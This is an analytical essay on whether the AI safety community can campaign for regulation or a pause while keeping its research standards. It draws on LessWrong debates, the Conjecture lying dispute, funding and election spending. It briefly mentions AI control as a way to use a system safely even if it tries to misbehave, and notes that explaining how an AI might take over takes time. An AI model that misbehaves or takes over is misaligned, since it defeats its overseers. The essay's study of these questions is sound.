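# Advocacy and research in AI safety: can one community do both without bending its standards of evidence?

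## How the question arose and what its terms mean

AI safety is the field of research on preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over advanced systems. Many people in the field think governments should regulate AI companies or stop the most advanced development altogether, and some of them campaign for this. Campaigning is in tension with research, because researchers are supposed to follow the evidence wherever it goes, while campaigners start from a conclusion and try to persuade people of it. Since 2023, members of the field have argued about whether one community can do both without loosening its standards of evidence, and they have not agreed on an approach.

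In 2023, a moderator of LessWrong, a web forum where many of the field's researchers publish and argue, raised the problem in a short comment on jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023). The forum member jacobjacob had arranged the conversation between Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development, and Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles worried that the habits of political argument would contaminate careful thinking, and Elmore thought the worry overdone. The moderator partly agreed with each, writing that much of the distaste for campaigning among LessWrong users looked like bias, but that there were also real arguments about the costs of campaigning and about how the movement could have an "advocacy arm" "without warping the epistemic culture we've built here". The moderator asked for a second conversation that would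 start from how to make this work.

### The terms

Advocacy is work meant to win support for a policy or course of action. It includes protests, public campaigns and lobbying, though US tax law defines lobbying more narrowly, as attempts to influence specific legislation. A group can therefore spend years calling for a pause in AI development while doing very little lobbying in the legal sense. An advocacy arm is a team or sister organisation that uses a research community's findings to campaign. It relies on the researchers' authority, so they have a stake in how it behaves.

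In the moderator's comment, "epistemic culture" roughly means the habits by which a group decides what to believe. The more exact term is "epistemic norms", a community's shared rules for when to accept, share or challenge a claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives as examples the rules that other teams must be able to replicate a finding, that a claim must survive attempts to refute it, and that researchers must report failed experiments.

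Such rules rest on four ideals that the sociologist Robert K. Merton set out in 1942. Communalism means that scientists share their findings openly. Universalism means that they judge a claim by the method behind it, whoever makes it. Disinterestedness means that they work for the growth of knowledge, not for their own or their party's gain. Organised scepticism means that the community tests every claim before accepting it, including the claims it would like to be true. Campaigning most obviously strains the last two, because a campaigner has something to win and a reason to test convenient results less strictly.

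AI safety depends on these norms more than most of computer science does. A safety researcher often has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure, whereas an ordinary AI researcher shows that a system can do something. Nobody can run the catastrophe as an experiment, and Navaie points out that the work has to proceed from sparse and indirect evidence. Researchers fill the gaps with judgement, which can be influenced by what they wish were true.

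The field's norms already have weaknesses. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the branch of AI safety concerned with making a system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their own limitations. Only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence for any exact rate, but they suggest that these researchers readily admit doubt and largely check their own work. If campaigning did start to influence that work, few outsiders would be in a position to detect it.

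The mechanism people fear most is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. Unlike a liar, a person who does this believes the result. Selective reporting, a related fault, means passing on only the true results that favour one side, so it requires no false belief. Feedback into research is the broader term for any way a campaign's needs change what researchers study, publish or believe.

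All of these faults can arise without a campaign. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, quotes a team of researchers who warned that people worried about AI may over-read experiments as showing "rogue" behaviour simply because they are worried. In the same article, a former OpenAI researcher describes the opposite bias inside the company, where claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A research community that stayed out of politics would still face these pressures, so the fair comparison is between research with campaigning and research as it already is.

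### Who does the research and who campaigns

AI companies now do much of the safety research themselves. Non-profits do another large share. Apollo Research and Redwood Research study risky behaviour in AI models, and METR evaluates the most advanced ones. Universities contribute too, though they lack the computing power to train the most advanced models. The non-profits get most of their money from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum. An article in Transformer found that one of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. The article criticises this arrangement, although Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. It describes funders and researchers who share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a few neighbourhoods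 of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and warns that people in such a circle can mistake agreement for truth.

Academic critics had made a similar complaint earlier. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists Ahmed and colleagues (2023) among the scholars who criticised the field's ties to effective altruism, to longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and to the rationalist community around LessWrong. The critics argued that these ties encouraged ideological sameness and excluded outside voices. The moderator wanted to protect a culture of careful reasoning from outside influence, whereas the critics thought it had too little outside influence already. They can both be right, because a group may reason carefully from assumptions that hardly any of its members would think to question.

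The campaign groups are younger and poorer. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, began with volunteers working in their free time and became a registered non-profit foundation in February 2024. PauseAI's appeal to funders, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, explains that PauseAI US, which Elmore came to lead, is a separate organization with its own leadership and approach. Stop AI is more confrontational. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders set it up because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law in protests. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three Stop AI members after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

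Some organisations do both research and advocacy under one name. *Field Building Projects*, from the Center for AI Safety, lists research, field-building and advocacy together as the organisation's projects. Field-building here means workshops, courses, fellowships and similar programmes for the wider research community. Palisade Research, another non-profit, also combines research with persuasion. The moderator's "advocacy arm" would be a more deliberate version of what these organisations already do.

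### From the letters of 2023 to the elections of 2026

AI researchers had campaigned before 2023. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of this activism, from the push for a ban on autonomous weapons to the Google employees' protest that preceded the company's decision not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Belfield attributed the successes to a coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power of workers who were hard to replace. That shared culture looks much like the sameness that Ahmed and colleagues criticized, which suggests that what helps a community campaign may not help it find its own mistakes.

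But the field had mostly raised the risk of catastrophe in private. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game", in which safety advocates took jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks and made their case from there. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Days later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings had drawn many researchers into the field, called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt enforced by states. In May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

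The letters showed that AI safety had a public audience. In the dialogue jacobjacob arranged, Elmore remembered crying with happiness at the polls that followed the March letter, because most people seemed to favour a pause and the field no longer had to work alone. Elmore also remembered colleagues responding to the *TIME* article with mockery and poor arguments, which was part of the reason Elmore took up organising. In September 2023 Elmore ran a protest at Meta's building in San Francisco against the company's release of its model weights, the files that let anyone run and alter a model. Miles attended with a sign that read "Careful Now". A protest in eight countries was planned for the next month.

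By then a researcher could no longer assume that only colleagues who knew how much weight to give a paper or blog post would read it. Disputes about candour followed. Conjecture, an AI company, accused many people in alignment of lying about their views. The participants in another forum dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, set out to discuss the accusation and expected it to lead to the question of how to balance advocacy with research.

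Three years on, advocacy about AI has grown well beyond a few protests, and election spending is the clearest measure of that growth. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that AI-focused super PACs, the US committees that may raise and spend without limit on elections, had spent $72.3 million as of 6 November 2026. Committees on the side of safety or of what Gage calls AI populism spent $44.4 million, and committees that investors and AI executives fund to hold off regulation spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million overstates the reach of the AI safety community because it includes spending by populists with other grievances against the industry. Some of the money also comes from an AI developer. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Public First, which has backing from Anthropic, gave $3 million in a single donation to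 a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a politician with a long record on AI safety.

Little of this wealth seems to have reached the groups that organise ordinary citizens. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup dated 25 November 2026, Gates (2026) calls them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, and arguably its most neglected part given how urgent the work is. Gates knows the groups well but is hardly neutral, having founded one of them, and most of the organisations wrote their own entries in the roundup, which nobody checked. Gates's group, Humans in Control, began in January 2026. According to *Announcing Humans in Control*, it hopes to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 US election and, in the long run, to secure an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

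Larger alliances have also formed. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped to start, claims more than fifty member organisations on four continents, including both advocacy groups and research bodies. One of its workstreams develops campaigns around messages "proven to move people from concern to action". That is a sensible way to choose a slogan, but it differs from how a research community tests a claim.

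Growth has not ended the argument. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) wrote on 10 November that involving the public was not very dangerous, and listed this among the points people around Grace still disagreed on.

### The positions and what divides them

Some people in the field want the research community to stay out of campaigning altogether because they expect the needs of a campaign to distort what researchers study and believe. Others reply that silence is also a distortion, because researchers who don't say what they think the evidence requires give everyone else a false picture of expert opinion. A third group favours separation, meaning rules that allow both kinds of work but keep their staff, money, publication decisions or public voice apart.

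Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. People disagree about whether arguing for a side changes what the arguer privately believes, and whether rules separating research from advocacy hold once careers and income depend on the campaign. They also disagree about whether scientists who took up causes over AIDS, nuclear winter and climate change did better or worse science as a result, and about how much public trust researchers lose by campaigning, and among whom. A reader who thinks that arguing changes belief and that the rules fail in practice has good reason to want researchers out of campaigns. If the rules mostly hold, that reason is much weaker, and the drawbacks of keeping quiet matter more.

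## The case for keeping a research community out of campaigning

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez proposed on LessWrong that about half of all alignment researchers should work on "buying time", which meant slowing the arrival of highly capable AI. Researchers would do this mainly by making the companies that build it more worried about catastrophe and giving them concrete safety measures to adopt. The three reasoned that a year's delay gives every researcher another year. They also thought the best researchers might be worth more than 50 to 100 times as much as a median one. In that case, a median researcher could do more good by buying time for the best researchers than by doing research.

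Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that the world would be a lot worse if more people followed this advice. His reply, which he labelled a quick rant, contains most of the case for keeping a research community out of campaigning. He did not want everyone to keep out, though. He wrote that buying time was among the top candidates for his own working hours, but that the thought of a community of 10,000 people all attempting it terrified him.

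### How campaigning could change a community

Habryka thought it much riskier to organise a group around political action than around shared habits of reasoning and shared confusions. He expected a community that spent most of its time on something close to advocacy to "very quickly go insane". He didn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that someone who stops believing AI is dangerous can remain a good member of a group that exists to find out whether it is, but would have little to contribute to a campaign based on that belief. Habryka worried especially about young people, who would spend their first years in the field convincing others of ideas they had barely had time to question.

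Campaigners may also be tempted to exaggerate and lie, because both can be quick ways to gain political power. Habryka predicted that this would alienate people of high integrity and muddle the field's concepts, both in public and in researchers' own minds. If those people then leave, the problem gets worse, because they were the most likely to object to further exaggeration.

Habryka thought the concept of alignment was already becoming muddled. People had recast arguments about alignment as machine-learning papers so that the wider machine-learning field would consider them. Some readers then thought that alignment researchers want to teach AI systems to reproduce moral philosophy, and others that a model would learn human values well enough if developers trained it on people's ratings of its answers. A commenter, TW123, replied that both topics were relevant to alignment, even if neither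 was the whole of it. Habryka's example of a muddled concept was therefore partly a disagreement about what "alignment" should mean.

Larsen and colleagues anticipated and answered this kind of objection in the post. They wrote that some of the field's claims were well supported, such as the claim that AI systems learn unintended goals, and that most machine-learning researchers had never seriously engaged with them. They also argued that outreach would help the field discover its own mistakes, because knowledgeable outsiders could point them out. This is a good defence of arguing with experts, but a weaker defence of campaigning to voters, few of whom could find a technical mistake.

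Elsewhere in the thread, Habryka said he believed he had seen advocacy affect research. Several times, he wrote, a point in an AI governance paper had confused him until he learned that the author did not really believe it and had included it to be taken more seriously or to be in a position to change policy later. He said this had happened substantially more often than he had learned something helpful from such papers. He named none of the papers, so nobody can check the count, but someone could test the complaint by asking authors in confidence which of their published claims they would defend.

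Habryka also worried that campaigns could backfire. People who hear how powerful AI will be may want to help build it, and vague public concern about safety may turn into a fight over who controls the technology. He cited environmentalists' resistance to nuclear power as an example of a movement working against its own aims. These are reasons to campaign carefully, or not at all, but they would apply even if campaigning had no effect on research.

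TW123 accepted much of this, agreeing that inexperienced people could easily do harm, and was unsure whether even trusted colleagues' efforts did more good than harm. But TW123 argued that the field could not leave strategy and policy alone, because the outcome would depend on companies and governments as well as on technical work. TW123 wanted to spread a safety culture, meaning habits such as watching closely for unexpected behaviour and refusing to accept simple explanations of failures. Habryka did not object to those habits, but he doubted that a community could promote them for long without its advocacy becoming a request for support and resources for itself.

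### Why a small compromise might not stay small

Another commenter asked Habryka why, with the world at stake, people shouldn't give up a little integrity to win political power and regain that integrity once the problem is solved.

Habryka answered first that the field would need its judgement most during the upheaval that advanced AI might cause, and that it had none to spare. During the Covid pandemic, he wrote, people in the community noticed the danger before most of the world but then locked themselves down too strictly and for too long. He also argued that solving alignment requires unusually clear thinking. He had seen clever people who set out to make AI safe persuade themselves to work on making it more capable, and he took this as a sign of how easily people go wrong.

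A movement with billions of dollars and thousands of bright young people will attract outsiders who want to use both for something else. According to Habryka, a group that reasons less well is worse at resisting these outsiders. Its members notice the flaws in one another's reasoning and trust one another less. They then behave more like adversaries, which lowers trust further.

Habryka ended with a well-known thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi money to take a pill that will make him slightly more willing to commit murder. After taking it, Gandhi objects a little less to the next pill. In the same way, a community that has traded some of its honesty for influence will care less about honesty when the next trade comes up.

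The thought experiment explains how one compromise could lead to another, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is. If Gandhi still objects strongly after the first pill, he refuses the second and the process stops. Habryka's only evidence that the AI safety community would keep compromising is a remark that many institutions have done so.

Another reply in the thread challenged the idea that integrity is worth trading away. The commenter wrote that when people decide whom to trust with power, they ask first whether that person will abuse it and only then whether they are competent. A reputation for honesty is therefore a political asset. This supports Habryka's advice against the trade, but it also helps the campaigners' case, because it suggests that an honest campaign could succeed.

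In 2026 Habryka returned to the problem of takeover in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, an essay that relies largely on parables. In one, a scientist founds a promising field, and newcomers who want publications fill it with flashy results on easier, related problems. Twenty years later the original problems remain unsolved. In another, the founder of a movement for a marginalised group's rights loses influence to leaders with more extreme views. She endorses them publicly even though she privately disagrees, because she can't risk making enemies in her own movement.

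When readers asked who threatened AI safety in this way, Habryka pointed to the AI companies. He estimated that more than half of the field's talent works for them, and said that the field's general sense of how hard alignment is now follows the companies' incentives. If he is right, staying out of politics has not protected the field's judgement, because the pressure came from its members' employers.

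One reader thought Habryka had this backwards, since conquerors have usually found divided peoples easier to control than united ones. Habryka replied that AI safety was united in the wrong way, as a loose movement that follows whoever has the most prestige at the time. He would worry less if it had formal membership and something like courts. He also liked the opposite remedy, which was to have several existing fields each think about AI on their own terms. He thought they would probably reason less well but be harder to hijack.

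### What the audience rewards

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a different argument in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (August 2025). He divided people who worry about AI catastrophe by what they ask for. "Radicals" want costly restrictions on AI development. His examples were PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. "Moderates", including Shlegeris, look for cheap measures that AI companies could adopt and try to get the companies to spend slightly more on safety.

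Shlegeris thought the two groups' audiences train them differently. He spends much of his time trying to persuade employees of AI companies, who know a great deal about AI and their own workplaces. If he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. If they reject an argument, they can say which step failed, and he can look for better evidence. He can admit doubts without losing their attention, and he expects some of these conversations to change his mind. He also makes specific requests, so he can see whether anyone acts on them.

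Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know little about AI and rarely notice technical errors. Radicals have to win these people's attention and won't keep it for long, so they have reason to sound confident and to write things that will spread. They may also need allies who share the demand but not the reasons for it. Shlegeris thought these pressures had a large effect. Many of the people he knew in radical advocacy seemed to him careless in their thinking and fond of slogans, and they learned much less about AI from their daily work than he did from his.

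He did not consider the claim a strong reason to think that moderates had the better strategy. He was excited about many radical projects and could imagine joining one. He also thought that working inside an AI company carried substantial risks to a person's judgement. He admitted to treating "moderate" and "works with AI companies" as nearly the same thing, although a moderate could instead push a government for small changes and deal with well-informed officials. He wrote the essay in about twenty minutes and later said he should have spent longer on it.

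This argument is in tension with Habryka's. Habryka's example of muddled concepts came from people writing for machine-learning researchers, an expert audience. Experts catch mistakes about their own subject, but they may also reward a writer for translating an unfamiliar problem into terms they already use. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay argued similarly that criticism from company staff keeps a moderate in touch with reality as the companies see it, so the moderate may pick up their assumptions and blind spots along with their knowledge.

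### Are moderates better placed?

Several commenters accepted that Shlegeris's audience was better informed but doubted that this made his conclusions more reliable. One observed that nearly every advantage on his list would apply even more to a physicist, and compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Moderates ask which cheap measures a company might adopt, while radicals ask how to change the way the world governs AI, which is much harder. Moderates may get clearer feedback partly because they work on an easier and less important problem.

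Another participant first denied that the two groups were working on different questions, then conceded about half the point. The rest of the objection is still useful, because radicals and moderates both need to know how fast AI will improve and why it might be dangerous, and their accuracy on those questions can be compared directly.

The most common complaint about moderates is that they become too friendly with AI companies, and Shlegeris agreed with it in the essay. A commenter explained that this might happen because the better people know and like a group, the harder it is for them to see that its work is harmful. The commenter added that the same process can turn regulators into allies of the industries they regulate. Someone else replied that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who are generally not the ones doing harm. The first commenter agreed that this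 weakened the effect.

Yudkowsky, who made the harshest reply, pointed to two reports by people at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. One compared computers with biological brains to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, and its median was about 2050. The other put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. He thought both were plainly absurd in retrospect, and that their writers went wrong by preferring conclusions that sounded reasonable to their friends.

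Other participants pointed out that Yudkowsky had misdated the first report and misdescribed a probability in the second. He was also attacking moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris had written about moderate strategies. Shlegeris added that hardly anyone in 2020 was pressing AI companies for specific safety practices, so the reports did not test his argument. The 2050 median now looks much too late, but the two sides disagreed less than Yudkowsky's tone suggested. The same report gave AI roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2040, and Habryka read Yudkowsky's own statements from 2021 as implying a median of about 2040 to 2045.

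Even so, he had named a pressure that Shlegeris's list leaves out. People may hold mild views because mild views are comfortable, even in a community that never campaigns. Two reports can't show how often this happens. Written forecasts from radicals and moderates, scored later, would be much better evidence.

Shlegeris wrote that LessWrong users paid little attention to the dangers of activism when they took it up. Joseph Miller, the main organiser of PauseAI UK, replied that he had thought about them a lot. A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning rejected the suggestion that radicals ignore how companies work. The volunteer wrote that a recent campaign had accused Google DeepMind of breaking specific promises about testing, and that the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel about it. But the volunteer also admitted to struggling to get real two-way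 conversation with people at the leading companies. Shlegeris thought radicals lacked this kind of feedback, so the volunteer's experience partly supports his explanation, even though the volunteer disputed his description of activists.

Informed feedback also has limits, because a moderate can see that a company has adopted a measure but may still not know who caused it. When asked whether his own persuasion had worked, Shlegeris said that companies were now researching AI control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it tries to misbehave. Another commenter thought the companies would probably have done so anyway.

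### One person's beliefs and a group's norms

The arguments so far contain two separate claims: that campaigning makes the campaigner's own beliefs less accurate, and that it weakens a community's epistemic norms.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US rejects the claim about individuals. In *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, Elmore uses the field's common distinction between a scout, who tries to see what is true, and a soldier, who defends a position. Elmore writes that some people would like to ban soldiering altogether because they fear that nobody can keep persuasion apart from the search for truth. Elmore calls this fear "wildly overblown" and describes acting as a scout when planning PauseAI US's work. That may be accurate, but a person whose reasoning had become motivated would sincerely report the same thing.

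A better test would randomly assign people to argue for a side and then measure what they privately believe, as experiments on self-persuasion do. Random assignment matters because real campaigners choose to campaign. If activists are more certain than researchers, activism may have made them so, or people who were already certain may be more likely to become activists. Shlegeris's impression of his radical acquaintances isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Within AI safety, people could record their forecasts before joining a campaign, and someone could later compare their accuracy with that of similar colleagues who stayed out.

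The claim about groups could be true even if no campaigner's private beliefs changed. Careful people might leave, slogans might attract recruits who care little about evidence, and members who know that a popular claim is exaggerated might stop saying so because the claim helps the cause. Shlegeris saw a similar problem among moderates. He agreed with a commenter that people who work with AI companies can't criticise them freely, but thought this harmed the group's thinking more than any one person's. He could still be blunt in private, including in fairly large groups, but people outside those conversations would hear only the milder version.

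A group of biased people can reach sound conclusions if its members are biased in different directions and criticize one another's work. This protection depends on outside checking, and Navaie found very little of it in alignment papers.

Experiments on individuals therefore can't settle the claim about groups. To test it, someone would have to follow research communities before and after they took up a cause and compare them with similar ones that did not. They could look at whether the communities still published results that embarrassed the campaign, whether members who corrected their own side kept their standing, and who left. Shlegeris suggested looking at historical analogies to understand the risks of activism before trying to reduce them.

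People usually compare campaigning on AI safety to past social movements, which offer little evidence about how campaigning affects research. When a critic gave environmentalism as an example of a movement that may have done more harm than good, Miller replied by citing the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the civil rights movement and Gay Pride. These are good evidence that campaigns can achieve great things, but none of them was a research community.

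Miller also argued that people who focus on the risks of activism overlook the risks of the status quo. He thinks governments are on course to allow terrible gambles with humanity's future. Someone could accept most of Habryka's fears and still agree with Miller, if a campaign would reduce the danger enough. Habryka would probably answer that somebody still has to solve alignment in the time a campaign gains, and that damage to the research makes that time less useful.

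## The case that silence distorts research too

Researchers may stay out of campaigns to protect their careers as well as their judgement. In the dialogue jacobjacob arranged, Elmore said the biggest obstacle to AI protests was probably people's fear for their job prospects, since they expected the AI companies to dislike the protests. She did not know whether the fear was justified. Miles said it sounded like cowardice. He accepted that someone might keep quiet to stay involved in decisions, but suspected that people had come up with this reason afterwards. By the end, he had moved towards thinking that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was itself a failure of rationality, though he wasn't fully convinced.

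If Miles is right, motivated reasoning can keep people out of campaigns as well as draw them in. A researcher who wants to keep a job at an AI company, or good relations with one, has a motive to believe that speaking up would achieve nothing.

### What a slogan leaves out

Miles still had a serious objection to protesting. He chose "Careful Now" for his sign at Meta partly because he wasn't sure what else would fit that he could fully endorse. He found AI policy so uncertain that shouting for a policy felt almost dishonest when he thought it had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse.

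Elmore replied that people take a broader message from a slogan than the policy it names. They learn from "Pause AI" that AI is dangerous and that they can support a solution that doesn't involve building more of it. She thought a slogan like this was less specific but still correct. A campaigner can be confident that AI development should stop for now while being unsure how long the pause should last or how it would work.

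Miles's 20 per cent doesn't make support for a pause dishonest. Someone who thinks a policy will probably help can reasonably back it, provided the possible harm isn't much larger than the possible benefit. Claiming certainty, or denying the doubt when asked, would be dishonest. A speech or website has room for a probability even if a sign doesn't, and Elmore said she had made sure that people at the Meta protest could find a fuller statement.

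But "Pause AI" is also vague about which AI to pause. Miles worried that people would take it to mean all AI, including narrow, task-specific systems that could save lives. He thought most AI had been good for people and wanted to single out artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Elmore said she did mean to pause development and deployment, and that developers should have to prove their systems safe before going ahead. Two people could therefore carry the same sign and disagree about whether to stop much of the industry. When someone in the conversation suggested more precise slogans, such as "Pause AGI", Elmore was open to some of them but warned that extra qualifiers could confuse people who basically had the right idea.

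Elmore also said she was not very concerned if people came away with a picture of AI biased towards danger, because she could only communicate so much and put the warning first. Such selective reporting is normal in a campaign but would be a serious fault in a research paper. Her argument therefore shows that a campaign can avoid falsehood, but not that campaigners and researchers can work by the same rules.

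Miles doubted that one person could follow the rules of both careful reasoning and politics. He compared the first to making computer chips in a clean room and the second to mud wrestling. In his view, people could stick to the truth, do what works in politics, or try to switch between the two. He didn't trust anyone who switched to keep the two apart, but Elmore thought people could.

Campaigners also can't control what their opponents do with a slogan. Elmore asked Meta not to share its model weights, which she thought was a simple message. Some people found it too technical, and someone on Twitter implied it was racist for supposedly assuming that foreign companies couldn't build equally powerful models. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay on political messaging, gives a more damaging example. Activists adopted "Defund the Police" in 2020 partly to make moderate reforms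 look reasonable by comparison. Republicans then attached the slogan to Democrats, most of whom had never supported it, and it became an obstacle to those reforms. Elmore chose "Pause AI" partly because she thought it was hard to mistake for something dangerous, whereas people who misunderstand a message about alignment may think it favours the opposite of what its supporters want.

Miles eventually agreed that a pause would be better than no pause, but he still wasn't convinced that campaigning for one would help. One of Elmore's fellow organisers was surer that the campaign was good than that a pause was. Elmore's defence of slogans does not really cover this organiser, because it depends on campaigners believing in their broad aim.

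Elmore said that only a few people could do the technical work while many more could advocate, and she told Miles she wouldn't want him to change what he was doing. Her argument is a good defence of letting other people campaign, but it gives researchers little reason to campaign themselves.

### Conjecture's charge

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture accused much of the AI safety community of lying. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they described reasoning they had heard from many people. These people thought that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but infeasible, and that if they called for it publicly, they would be taken less seriously on more feasible proposals. They therefore promoted the feasible proposals and kept quiet about wanting a stop, without saying anything outright false. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding one's beliefs is lying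 if it will predictably lead others to believe something false, whatever the intention.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out the safety conditions they will meet as they build more powerful systems. According to Leahy and Alfour, many people endorsed these policies much more loudly than they expressed their private belief that a saner world would stop developing AGI. As a result, people told Conjecture that it was in a minority and that most of the community thought there was an acceptable way to continue. Each person who kept quiet therefore made it harder for others to speak. Leahy and Alfour wanted a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about grave matters.

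In the most popular reply, a commenter objected to the word "lying". He thought that hiding a belief could be misleading, or even dishonest, but that most people wouldn't call it a lie. He also thought people could honestly support their second choice. For example, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage could campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour said he was disappointed to hear people argue that lies of omission aren't lies.

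The minimum-wage example answers part of the charge, since a researcher can believe that a pause would be best and still honestly support a weaker policy. But the example doesn't excuse researchers who let politicians assume that the weaker policy is, in the researchers' own view, enough to meet the danger, and this was Leahy and Alfour's main complaint.

It is harder to know how common this was. Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations and gave no count. Someone could check by surveying researchers anonymously and comparing their answers with the same group's public statements. Some of what looked like concealment may have been real disagreement. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, which is otherwise sympathetic to the charge, acknowledges that effective altruists were clearly split over how dangerous AI was.

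The argument so far is about misleading the public, but Habryka suggested in a discussion of the post with Alfour that silence could also damage research. He said that when a group makes some truths taboo, the effects "radiate out" into the rest of its thinking. For example, if researchers feel they can't say that development may have to stop, they may also avoid studying how governments could verify a stop. Then, when someone proposes a stop, it looks impractical because nobody has worked out the details. Habryka presented his claim about taboos as his own model of how groups think and gave no evidence for it, but it is as plausible as his fear that campaigning would damage a community's reasoning.

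*You aren't in charge of the Overton window* adds that people who say what they think can learn which parts are wrong, because others can object to the actual claim. People who wait for a better moment can always decide that it hasn't come, so they never find out that they waited too long. The essay argues that years of careful messaging about AI risk left effective altruists less prepared to speak plainly when public interest suddenly arrived. It concedes that most of the credibility they built in those years seems to have helped.

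Most of the people Conjecture accused were softening their views to gain influence with companies and governments, which is a quiet form of advocacy, rather than avoiding politics. A researcher with no political plans has less reason to do this. The charge supports candour, but it also gives some support to Habryka's worry that people who seek influence start to shade the truth. A researcher could meet Conjecture's demand by publishing a clear statement of how large they think the risk is and what should be done about it, and then returning to their research.

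### Three ways of holding back

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka discussed Conjecture's charge with Olivia Jimenez, one of the three people who had proposed "buying time" in 2022. Jimenez had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and had once held similar views, but had become more sympathetic to people in government after moving to Washington. They considered several kinds of behaviour that Conjecture had grouped together as lying.

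One form of silence is leaving out a worry because it is hard to explain. Jimenez had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival. Explaining how an AI system might take over also takes a long time, so Jimenez was often tempted to mention the subject briefly and move on to something closer to the policy at hand, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. Habryka was sympathetic, because some contractors had concluded that he ran a web start-up after he tried to explain his own work to them. But Jimenez thought that an official who hears mainly about terrorists will get a false idea of what the speaker considers most important.

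Jimenez also described people using a milder tone than they feel. Someone might say, for example, that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that governments should balance innovation with safety. That person isn't lying, but doesn't sound like someone who thinks everyone might die. Officials may then mention catastrophic risk in a press release without treating a 10 per cent chance of it as an emergency. Critics have accused climate scientists of similar understatement. Jimenez didn't think people should always sound alarmed, because some audiences would laugh at them.

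Both speakers were more critical of people who concealed their affiliations. Several people in AI governance had told Jimenez that they would play down their friendship if anyone asked, and had asked Jimenez to do the same, so an honest answer would have looked like a betrayal. Habryka had often heard that effective altruists in Washington recruited one another into important policy jobs, asked others to keep quiet about how strong their connections were, and punished people who talked about them openly.

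Habryka thought such secrecy could be justified when people had good reason to expect unreasonable treatment, as gay people and dissidents under authoritarian governments often have. He didn't think effective altruists met this standard after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors and lobbied heavily in Washington. The public now had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. Jimenez thought some of the stigma was undeserved and was more willing to let people keep their distance from the movement. They didn't have to mention their connections, as long as they answered honestly when asked and didn't ask others to cover for them.

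These acts mislead people to different degrees. Someone who leaves out a difficult idea can explain it at the next meeting, and a listener can ask for more. A mild tone is harder to correct because the listener doesn't know that anything is missing. Concealed affiliations are worse still, because they keep listeners from judging whether experts who seem independent really are. They can mislead researchers too, since agreement among people who secretly work together is weaker evidence than it seems.

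Habryka feared that discovery would cause an "irrecoverable loss of trust". He imagined people in the American and British governments realising that an intense social group with a shared ideology had gained enormous power without their noticing. Because they wouldn't know who belonged to it, they might suspect everyone. He called this a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction", after the senator who led the hunt for communists in the American government in the 1950s. The field did face a political backlash in 2026, though concealment may not have caused it. Habryka also pointed out that secrecy hides the problems it creates, so there would be little warning.

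He also blamed caution for lost time. He said that for about five years governance specialists had been the loudest in telling others not to discuss existential risk in public, and that policy began to move only when people ignored them in 2023. He thought the field could have spoken out at least a year earlier. Jimenez wasn't convinced that people could have done so before ChatGPT without the ridicule they feared, and Habryka admitted that the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 might explain the change. Because people began speaking openly within months of those releases, this history can't show how much the earlier silence delayed policy.

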